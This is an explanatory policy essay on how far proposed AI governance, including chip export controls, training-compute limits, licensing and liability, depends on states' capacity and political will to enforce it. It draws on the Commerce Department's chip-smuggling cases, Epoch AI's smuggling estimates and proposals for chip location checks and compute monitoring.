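# How much proposed AI governance depends on strong state enforcement capacity

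## What a rule needs from the state that enforces it

Most of the debate about AI governance concerns what the rules should be, but rules also need someone to enforce them. Most proposals assume a state that can find out when a company breaks a rule, prove it, impose a penalty and enforce it. Many states cannot do all of this, and even capable ones can do it only in some fields.

Four instruments come up repeatedly in these proposals. Chip export controls bar firms from selling the most powerful AI chips to certain countries or buyers without government permission. Limits on training might forbid training runs (the long computations that produce models) above a given size, or require developers to report them. Governments would usually measure size by compute, the computing power that goes into a run. Under a licensing regime, a company would need an authority's approval before it developed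 or released a frontier model (one among the most capable in existence at the time). Liability rules let courts order a company to pay for harm that its system has caused, and are meant to make companies careful in advance.

### State capacity

State capacity is a state's practical ability to carry out its decisions across its territory. The idea owes much to *The autonomous power of the state* (1984), in which the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished despotic power from infrastructural power. Despotic power is the range of things that rulers may do without negotiating with anyone outside the government. Infrastructural power is the ability to "implement logistically political decisions throughout the realm". Mann illustrates the difference with the Red Queen, who can have anyone near her executed on a whim, but whose subjects are fairly safe once they are out of her sight. The leaders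 of a modern democracy cannot execute people on a whim, but their tax office can assess incomes at source from Alaska to Florida.

AI governance depends mainly on infrastructural power. A government could have unlimited legal authority to shut down data centres and still not know where they are. Mann traces the growth of infrastructural power to techniques such as literacy, standard weights and measures, and faster communications. He adds that private groups also gain from these techniques, so the state does not automatically have more control over a more advanced society.

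Economists came to the subject through taxation. In *The origins of state capacity*, Besley and Persson (2009) observed that standard theory assumes a bureaucracy "able and willing to enforce any tax policy", and built a model without that assumption. In their model, legal capacity (courts, judges and property registers) limits how well a government can protect contracts, and fiscal capacity (a tax administration and a system for checking compliance) limits how much it can tax.

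The reasoning behind the tax limit also applies to other rules. Suppose that a trader who moves into the informal economy keeps 60% of what she would have earned openly. At any tax rate above 40% she does better by moving, so 40% is the highest rate the government can enforce, even if the law allows more. To raise that limit, the government has to invest in advance, and the benefit comes only in a later period. Besley and Persson also note that war has played a part in such investments. Britain, for example, introduced its first income tax in the 1798 budget, under the pressure of the Napoleonic war. Much of an AI regulator's capacity therefore comes from decisions that other people made long ago for other reasons.

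Nobody can observe state capacity directly, so *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman, 2021) infers it from 21 indicators. These include the number of police officers per 1,000 people, the frequency of censuses, and the share of tax revenue that comes from income taxes, which are hard to collect. Hanson and Sigman treated each indicator as a noisy measure of state capacity, which they estimated for each year from 1960 to 2015. The indicators cover raising revenue, coercion and administration, three abilities that they expected to support one another. The estimates fit that expectation, since only a model with a single dimension gave consistent results, and states that are good at one of these things tend to be good at the others.

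The index is useful for separating strong states from weak ones in general, but less useful for judging whether a state could enforce AI rules. The series published as Our World in Data's *State Capacity Index* (2023) stops in 2015, and none of its indicators measures whether officials could inspect a data centre or judge a safety test. Capacity can also vary across policy areas, as Hanson and Sigman acknowledge, and a single national score cannot show that variation.

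### Capacity, political will and reach

To enforce a rule, a state needs enforcement capacity, political will and reach, and the rule can fail if any one of them is lacking. Enforcement capacity is the part of state capacity used to make people obey rules: staff, skills, information, courts and money. Political will means that those in charge want the rule enforced. Hanson and Sigman warn that an observer who judges capacity by results may mistake a decision not to use power for an inability to use it. Reach means that the state's law and officials can act on the person, firm, chip or model concerned.

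Splitting enforcement into four steps, together called the enforcement chain, makes it easier to locate a failure. The enforcer has to detect a possible violation, judge whether it broke the rule, impose a sanction, and make the sanction hold. Every instrument of AI governance, from chip controls to liability, requires all four steps.

New York City's enforcement of its automated hiring law shows how a lack of capacity can leave violations undetected. Local Law 144 requires employers that screen candidates with automated tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify the candidates. The city had the necessary jurisdiction, since the law covers hiring and promotion within it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a state audit of enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The responsible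 city agency had reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The state auditors found at least 17 potential cases in the same 32. The agency relied on complaints, yet 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. It also hadn't consulted the city's own technology office. The agency mainly lacked procedures and skill. Indifference may have played some part, but the agency did carry out reviews and accepted most of the auditors' recommendations.

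Clear cases of an agency lacking the will to enforce a rule are harder to find, because officials seldom announce it. New York's Department of Buildings comes close. Construction Dive reported that state auditors found many cases where immediate hazards at a building site had gone unaddressed and the department took no further enforcement action, such as issuing a violation for failure to certify a correction. Writing another violation takes little work compared with finding the hazard, so the department looks more like it chose not to press builders harder than like it was unable to. A shortage of staff could still account for part of the inaction. The department objected that it could not act on what the auditors saw during their own site visits, since none of its inspectors were there.

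The will to enforce rules may be a particular problem with AI. Mann argued that capitalist democracies are strong in relation to individuals and weaker groups but feeble in relation to dominant ones, and the largest AI developers are rich and well connected. Will can also disappear much faster than capacity. Courts and tax offices take decades to build, while a president can revoke an executive order with a signature. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes one such revocation, in January 2025, of a US order that had directed federal action on AI safety and security.

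The plainest example of the need for reach is Clearview AI, a US company that collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells a facial recognition service. The French, Greek, Italian and Dutch data protection authorities fined it roughly 100 million euros in total, and regulators also issued several bans, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation whose account appears in The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Regulators detected the violations, ruled on them and imposed sanctions, but noyb says that Clearview, which has no establishment in the European Union, has not paid. This is one side's version, since noyb is Clearview's opponent in the dispute. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who could face jail, especially if they travel to Europe. A state's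 reach can therefore be partial, since a state that cannot collect a fine from a company may still be able to act against its executives.

### When a violation pays

How well does the chain have to work? The usual starting point in economics is an argument by Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by using their time and resources in some other way. Let Y be the gain from the offence, f the penalty in money terms, and p the probability of conviction. The offender keeps the gain either way and pays the penalty only if convicted, so the expected utility is

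EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

For an offender who cares only about the average outcome, this reduces to Y − pf. If obeying would gain them nothing, a violation is worthwhile when the gain (Y) exceeds the probability of punishment (p) times the penalty (f).

In a hypothetical case, a company would gain $20 million from a forbidden training run, and the fine is $100 million. If the chance of punishment is 25%, the expected fine is $25 million, and the company does better to obey. At 10%, the expected fine is only $10 million, and violating the rule is profitable. The break-even point is 20%. A legislature that could not raise the chance of punishment above 10% could instead raise the fine to $250 million, which would bring the expected fine back to $25 million. The larger fine would deter the company only if the company could pay it, which is a serious limit on liability in particular.

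Becker's p is the share of offences that end in a conviction. A fine punishes a violator only if the enforcer also imposes and collects it, so the chance of punishment is the product of the success rates at all four steps. Suppose an enforcer detects 50% of violations, proves 80% of those it detects, imposes a fine in 75% of the cases it proves, and collects 80% of the fines. None of these rates looks alarming on its own, but the overall chance of punishment is 24%, barely enough to make the 100 million fine work. If detection falls to 30% and nothing else changes, the chance drops to about 14% and the violation becomes profitable again.

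Figures from the New York hiring law provide a rough check. If the 17 potential cases were all genuine violations, the city agency caught about one in 17, or 6%, among the employers it reviewed. The maximum penalty is 1,500 dollars per violation per day, so even if every detected violation had drawn the full amount, an employer's expected fine would have been under 90 dollars per violation per day.

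The same arithmetic explains why governments are drawn to heavy penalties. Raising the probability of punishment costs money for police, courts and equipment. Becker cites average public spending of about 500 dollars per reported offence for seven major felonies in the United States in 1965. In his model, total spending rises with the number of offences. That matters if AI multiplies offences and overloads enforcers. A fine costs society almost nothing, because the money changes hands. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is therefore a tiny chance of an enormous fine. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, English-speaking countries tended to catch few offenders and punish those they convicted severely.

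When Becker wrote, people with judicial experience commonly held that offenders respond more to a change in the probability of punishment than to a change in its severity, and early statistical studies of the seven felonies usually found the same. If AI companies respond this way too, a government with poor detection cannot fully make up for it with larger penalties. Data on felonies cannot show, however, whether a company's board weighs risk the way a burglar does. The condition also does not cover every reason people obey. Becker's model has a separate term for other influences, including a person's willingness to commit an illegal act, and plenty of firms comply with rules they could profitably break. Such firms reduce the enforcer's workload, but they do not help much with a rule meant to stop the one developer willing to take the risk.

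### Assumptions that proposals leave unstated

People who draft AI policy seldom spell out what their rules need from the state. In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked what would have to be true for each of five US proposals to work. The proposals were OpenAI's 2023 statement of its approach to frontier risk; Zero Trust AI Governance, a plan from three civil society groups; a paper by 24 scholars on regulating frontier AI; SB-1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024; and a framework for extreme risks from four US senators. All except OpenAI's give most oversight to government.

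Four of the five proposals depend on a government with enough talent and capacity for technical tasks such as setting standards. Four also need an industry of independent auditors able to examine AI systems, although earlier research had found obstacles to building one, including auditors who lack independence and poorly scoped standards. Narayanan and colleagues had to derive these conditions by comparing the actors in each proposal with the tasks it gives them. The paper by the 24 scholars is a partial exception, since it lists adequate time and resources for auditors as a precondition.

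The senators' framework has the most conspicuous gap, because it provides for detecting violations but specifies no sanction for them. It would require developers to notify an oversight body before training a frontier model and to obtain a licence before deploying one. Sellers of computing power would have to report large purchases and screen their customers. The document was short, and its drafters later turned it into a bill, so the omission may only reflect an early stage of drafting.

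SB-1047 went much further. It would have let California's attorney general sue violators and given the office developers' safety protocols, audit reports, incident reports and records of computing use. The doubt is whether the office would have had the capacity to use them, because only someone with the right training can spot a violation in a safety protocol.

Narayanan and colleagues discuss political will, noting that companies may resist regulation and lobby against it, and that officials who take on AI must give up other projects. But none of the shared assumptions they list is about whether the developer, the chips or the customer would be somewhere American officials could act. That omission may be natural for a small set of proposals with a US focus, since many of the leading developers are American. A government elsewhere that wanted to regulate models built in California would have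 to start with the question of where it could act.

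## Controls on the sale of AI chips

Chip export controls have been in force since 2022, so they have a longer enforcement record than most rules on AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a small agency inside the US Commerce Department, enforces them. In October 2022 Commerce restricted exports to China of all advanced chips with certain characteristics, and it tightened the rules a year later, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. In April 2025 Commerce began to require licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, but it lifted that restriction in July.

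### From the factory to the data centre

The factory is the easiest place to apply the rule. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them. BIS has to define which chips the rule covers and then get a handful of large firms to follow it. Those firms have known addresses and a lot to lose. Chinese buyers also have few good alternatives. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that only two of 22 notable AI models developed exclusively in China were trained on Chinese chips. Controls can still fail at the factory stage. When CNAS wrote the report, TSMC was under investigation over chips it had made for Huawei, a Chinese company on a US trade blacklist.

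At the next stage, an exporter applies for a licence to ship certain chips to a certain customer, and BIS officers judge whether the customer is genuine and what it will do with them. This takes skill, but BIS does not have to find the applicants, because they want an answer and bring the paperwork. Many sales, however, need no licence because the controls do not cover the destination. BIS can still act against a buyer in such a country, but only if it already suspects the buyer. It can then add the buyer to its Entity List (the blacklist) or send the seller an "is informed" letter, which formally tells the seller that it needs a licence to ship to that customer (Gioino, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, 2026).

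The seller does most of the checking when chips ship. BIS can demand sales records and hold shipments, but it relies on Nvidia and the companies that build servers around Nvidia's chips to know their customers. CNAS points out that AI chip companies typically lack the deep experience with sensitive exports that defence firms have. They also make money on every sale. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies could be trusted "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

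Enforcement becomes much harder after the first sale. A server can pass from the first buyer to a distributor, and then to companies in other countries whose owners are hard to identify. CNAS thought the most likely smugglers were shell companies that buy modest quantities from resellers, and real cloud companies that act as fronts, buying in bulk and sending on some of the chips. BIS would have to follow thousands of transactions that nobody reports to it, so CNAS proposed that exporters and owners notify the bureau whenever a controlled chip crosses a border or changes hands. Once a chip is in China, US officials can neither inspect nor seize it, and Chinese police have no reason to help because selling export-controlled chips is legal there.

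The last safeguard is the end-use check, an inspection to see whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and are used as stated. BIS needs officers abroad to do these checks, and the host government has to let them work. Inspectors also need to look for diversion. According to press reporting that Epoch quotes, one broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was so large that it triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff, but they came to check that the customer had installed the equipment properly.

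### The bureau's money and staff

In June 2025, CNAS reported that BIS had a budget of $191 million, of which about $55 million a year went to export enforcement. CNAS estimated that smugglers in three reported cases had probably made $140 million in profit. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for the 2026 fiscal year, but BIS received $235 million (Easterling, *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase For FY 2027*, 2026). That was a 23% rise, a little over a third of the increase the White House had requested.

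The bureau has asked for $450 million for 2027. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) lists what the money would pay for: 290 more enforcement agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, 38 specialised engineers to advise on licences and testify in criminal cases, and 40 more export control officers abroad. Another 40 positions would be for work on tariffs, which the bureau also handles. The request mentions 1,077 positions. Easterling reads these as new jobs, but the number makes more sense as the bureau's total, since the listed additions come to only 465.

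The bureau's headcount meanwhile fell by 101, or 19%, after 2024, according to a Bloomberg report carried in TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Nearly a fifth of the 218 employees in the unit that writes rules and handles licences had left, including at least 15 licensing officers. Nine of the senior officials who left had worked there for at least a decade. Most of the new money in the 2026 budget is for enforcement jobs, so it will do little to replace the people who left. New agents also take time to become useful, and even if the bureau hires hundreds of them, it will still need people who can tell them whether a given server falls under the rules.

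Licensing has also slowed. In the first half of 2025, members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited an average of 76 days for licences to ship chips to allies such as Canada and Japan. The average for all applications in fiscal 2023 was 38 days. These figures cover different sets of goods, so the real slowdown may be smaller or larger than a doubling. Bloomberg's sources also said that BIS processed about 25% fewer licences in 2025 than the year before. A person familiar with the bureau responded that applications had fallen by 15% and that the government had shut down for 43 days. The fall in applications would explain much, but not all, of the drop, since BIS processed about 12% fewer licences per application.

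More staff might not clear the backlog. Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, whereas his predecessors had rarely got involved in individual applications. But the person familiar with the bureau said the administration's closer control had not caused a backlog.

### How much gets through

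Totals for smuggled chips are inferred because nobody counts them. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, a unit that lets analysts add up chips of different power. At the median estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of all the compute in China, and at the top of the interval they would make up most of it.

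Epoch based this figure on two estimates. The first starts with chips diverted from legitimate supply chains. Epoch compiled the cases alleged in indictments and news investigations during 2024 and 2025, which came to roughly 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of that compute. Epoch then reduced the total, because some allegations may be false or inflated and some chips may never have reached China, and scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

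Epoch's second estimate is based on the grey market inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and, for most of the period, a yearly volume of about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller. Because some buyers arrange their own smuggling outside this market, Epoch assumed that sellers handle about 82% of the smuggled chips and adjusted the total upwards. The median estimate was about 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

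Epoch then combined the two estimates by averaging simulated draws from each, with more weight on diversion. The combined median is still closer to the resale figure because both distributions have a long upper tail, and averaging draws from such distributions raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, but some of that narrowing is unwarranted if the two estimates share the same errors. The estimates do overlap, since both rely heavily on a small number of press investigations and may count some of the same chips.

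The least certain input is the detection rate, the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch's median estimate is about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. The estimated total is the known amount divided by the detection rate, so raising the rate from 10% to 80% cuts the estimate to one-eighth. Epoch's medians imply that about 130,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents remain after it discounts for doubtful evidence, though combining medians gives only an approximate figure. The table applies different detection rates to both the 130,000 and the full 282,000.

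| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled if 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China | Total smuggled if all 282,000 did |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 520,000 | 1.1 million |
| 50% | 260,000 | 560,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 | 350,000 |

No one has measured how much chip smuggling is detected, so Epoch based its estimate on tax evasion, where the authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect 33%. It considered these closer comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling involves financial fraud. It also set the rate higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier deals. That is a reasonable way to estimate how much smuggling has come to light, but it also means that much of the detection happens after the chips are gone, whereas an export control is supposed to stop them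 from arriving.

CNAS had earlier given a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch's estimate for the same year is 169,000 chips. The gap is wider in computing power, mainly because Epoch assumed that more of the chips were recent models. Epoch estimates 159,000 H100-equivalents and converts the CNAS figure to 103,000. A third estimate, by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, is 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The three estimates are close, but their agreement adds less confidence than three independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS number and Epoch modelled much of its resale estimate on the CNAS method.

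Even so, the estimates allow a rough test of deterrence. Epoch suggests that smuggled servers may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so someone who buys $100 million worth could make $50 million to $100 million before other costs. On Becker's reasoning, a 25% chance of punishment would deter a smuggler who cared only about the average outcome if the penalty were more than four times the gain, or $200 million to $400 million. CNAS thought that several cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million, so the penalties the law allows are close to the size needed. But the 25% includes smuggling that only journalists have uncovered. If half of all discoveries end in a penalty that someone pays, the chance of punishment is 12.5% and the necessary penalty doubles. This calculation leaves out the risk of prison, which would reduce the financial penalty needed.

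### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) is a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. US prosecutors have charged several people connected with it, including a co-founder, over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers. The co-founder denies the charges. According to Epoch's account of the indictment, the servers went to a company that could not have stored or used so many, and brokers sent most of them on to China. Prosecutors explicitly place only $510 million worth in China, in April and May 2025, so Epoch counted between half and all of the $2.5 billion as having reached China.

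Epoch notes that BIS had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the company long before the indictment became public. The bureau had therefore detected something and acted on it, and the long delay was between suspicion and charges. Some delay is normal in a criminal case of this size.

It is less clear whether chips imported by Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, went to China. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to press reporting quoted by Epoch. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would be the second-largest diversion on Epoch's list, but the gap does not prove that they went to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did.

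The Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) published the official timeline in a joint statement in November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after detecting suspicious activity through its own monitoring. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the case. The departments announced no charges against the company in the statement.

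Huang's role turned the case into a scandal. According to the timeline *AI and spies* (2026), The New York Times reported in October 2026 that US intelligence officials believed she was passing information to Beijing, and China's foreign ministry called the allegations baseless. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, has acknowledged an affair with her. He first told congressional investigators that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. By the end of the 11-hour interview, he had accepted that some Nvidia chips had gone there, according to Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat who took part. Two days later, he told the Senate that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes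 this as his first acknowledgement of the smuggling. He still maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law.

He may be right about that. Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, and Nvidia says that BIS never sent it an "is informed" letter about the company. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed voluntarily, the year after Commerce began investigating the company. The end-use check went well, since Singapore cooperated and BIS had agents available to go, but it came only after Megaspeed had bought a great many chips.

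### Will and capacity at the Commerce Department

Sending a letter takes almost no staff time, so a staff shortage can hardly explain why BIS never formally warned Nvidia. One innocent explanation is that warning the seller might have tipped off the buyer. Another possible explanation is that senior officials did not want to restrict Nvidia's sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner, according to Gioino.

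In December 2026, CBS News published more serious allegations in *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), citing four people familiar with enforcement at BIS. According to passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025, and investigators became so frustrated by interference from Lutnick and others that they began taking cases to the FBI. Raw Story's *'This stinks to high heavens'* (2026) reports that one source spoke of 50 or 60 investigations that officials had "macheted down" after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. A spokesman for Lutnick called any allegation of interference "completely false".

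Raw Story also cites earlier Bloomberg reporting on the Megaspeed case that Nvidia's chief counsel called Kessler in the summer of 2025 to ask whether BIS had played a role in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. In the weeks that followed, BIS staff had to send every request concerning Nvidia through Kessler. This requirement gave one political appointee the power to stop an inquiry without anyone having to announce a decision. The timing does not prove that the call led to the requirement, and there can be good reasons for central control over a sensitive case.

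The government describes its record very differently. In their joint statement, the two departments cited 17 defendants charged in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling under the Trump administration. They also claimed an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties over the Biden administration. Only weeks earlier, prosecutors had charged the owner of a technology company with using false paperwork and third countries to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026).

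Both accounts could be accurate. The penalty figure covers every kind of export control case, so it is weak evidence about chip enforcement. Dozens of other investigations could have stalled even though six succeeded, and some of the six may have succeeded because the FBI took over. A former law enforcement official told CBS that the Supermicro case began at Commerce, and that investigators don't normally bring in a partner unless they are "really stopped up".

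If CBS's sources are right, the failure was mainly a lack of political will. By their account, the investigators had found cases and wanted to continue, and another part of the government was able to take them up. An agency that lacks capacity would have missed the violations or had no time to pursue them. But the sources are anonymous and may have grievances against their superiors, and managers who cut back 60 investigations might also have been setting priorities after the bureau lost a fifth of its staff. Lutnick may have to answer these questions under oath, because the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

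Trade policy offers a better-documented example of competing priorities. In October 2025 Kessler championed a rule against subsidiaries of companies under US sanctions. Within days China announced a programme to limit American access to rare earth magnets, citing the rule as part of its justification. The United States soon suspended the rule as part of a trade truce, Bloomberg reported. The president had decided that something else mattered more, regardless of how well BIS could have enforced the rule. Chip controls could be bargained away in the same way, even if BIS had a larger budget.

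### Checking where the chips are

BIS could manage with fewer inspectors if chips helped prove where they are. CNAS recommended that chip designers add software that lets an owner show that a chip is not in China. BIS could then make regular proof a condition of importing chips. This would put the burden of proof on the owner, so a company that could not account for its chips would fail the condition even if no inspector visited.

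The most demanding version checks a chip's location by timing a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have produced. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the message gets there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because a poor connection can also cause delay. The method therefore works best for confirming that a chip is near its owner's stated location, and it needs servers close enough to tell neighbouring countries apart. Controlling what a chip computes is a separate and harder task.

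The Chip Security Act would put location checks into US law. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require that chips going abroad have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable". Commerce would choose the mechanism. The options include periodic audits at the buyer's site, signals from the chip, and statements from the companies themselves, though such statements would add little to the present system.

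Rehman, a blogger who says they have no legal experience, objects that audits at predictable intervals would let a company arrange its stock before the inspectors came. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving at random or at very short notice. The objection is sound, but random visits would require more overseas officers, and location checks are supposed to reduce the need for them.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, has said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on this.

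The bill is not yet law. In mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill. The defence bill had passed the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026), and negotiators expected to release the final text in December. Meanwhile, BIS had issued a rule on another gap (Dille, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, 2026). Location checks would do nothing, for instance, about Chinese companies that rent chips in data centres abroad.

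Even a technically perfect check would handle only part of enforcement. It would raise the detection rate for chips sold from now on, and it might reveal a gap like Megaspeed's within days. Someone would still have to find out why a chip had stopped responding. If a million chips abroad took part and 1% stopped responding because of faults or repairs, BIS would have to separate 10,000 innocent cases from the actual violations. It would then need lawyers to prove the violations and foreign partners to help punish them. The hundreds of thousands of chips that have probably already reached China would remain there.

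If the CBS account is correct, better detection would not have changed much, because investigators already had their suspects. Location data might help indirectly if it went to the FBI and Congress as well as BIS, because one official could then no longer quietly drop a case. As a more direct remedy, CNAS asked Congress to let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep a share of the penalty. These lawsuits could go ahead when an agency's leaders were unwilling to act, but they would still need a court with jurisdiction over the smuggler and a defendant who could pay.

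## Limits on training and monitoring of computing power

Export controls govern the sale of chips, so a government that wants to limit the use of lawfully installed chips needs other rules. Most proposals start from a training compute threshold, a number of operations above which a training run falls under a rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for the appeal of this approach: large training runs need so much hardware and electricity that officials can detect them, governments can restrict access to the chips, and operations can be counted.

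### Reports from developers and cloud companies

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Until the president revoked it in January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report large training runs and cloud companies to report large clusters. To administer these rules, a state needs little more than an office that can read the reports, but it has to rely on developers' own figures. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to check those figures or find unreported runs.

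*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches a stronger form of oversight. Companies would notify the government before a frontier training run, and regulators might later have to approve it. Auditors would receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. They could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for an undeclared run. A company that refused oversight would lose access to new chips. Belfield assumes that only five to ten very large companies matter, so a fairly small regulator could do the work.

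Many developers rent their computing power, so cloud companies could do some of the checking. A cloud company would verify who a large customer is, who owns it and what it wants the chips for, in a process modelled on banks' customer checks. The company already records chip-hours for billing, and it could use those records to flag customers approaching a threshold, without looking at their code.

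A customer can get around this by splitting the work. The language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. Ansari cites an analysis by RAND, a US research organisation, that says its developers could in theory have disguised the run as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations. If they had used several cloud companies, none would have seen the total. Detecting the run would have required combining the companies' records, and for foreign providers that would require another government's help. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Customer checks also don't cover developers who own their chips.

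### What a ban on large training runs would require

Some proposals would forbid large training runs worldwide. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt. The regime in the paper comes from a draft treaty that Barnett co-wrote, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The limit is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Other proposals would ban runs only above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷, according to a comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap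 and Barten, 2026).

The authorities would first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues give this job to police and intelligence services, which would combine sales records, mandatory declarations, electricity data, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Smuggled chips are especially likely to lack records. Even when the owner is known, the building may not be, since Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

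Owners would then have to move their chips into monitored data centres. The draft treaty allows no more than 16 H100-equivalents together anywhere else, a cluster that cost about $500,000 in 2025. The rule would therefore cover many universities and medium-sized companies, and officials would need the legal power to make them comply. A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations but about five years to reach 10²⁴.

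Monitoring takes the most staff. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips, and would also use tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, in which a data centre declares everything it has run, inspectors verify the declarations, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

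This method needs nearly complete records. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can verify 95% of them, the remaining 360,000 are enough for about 5 × 10²³ operations, half the treaty's limit. Two months of this unverified time would be enough to break the limit. Inspectors could rerun some of the declared work to check it, but only in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". If monitoring fails, states can switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the AI services that the chips provide.

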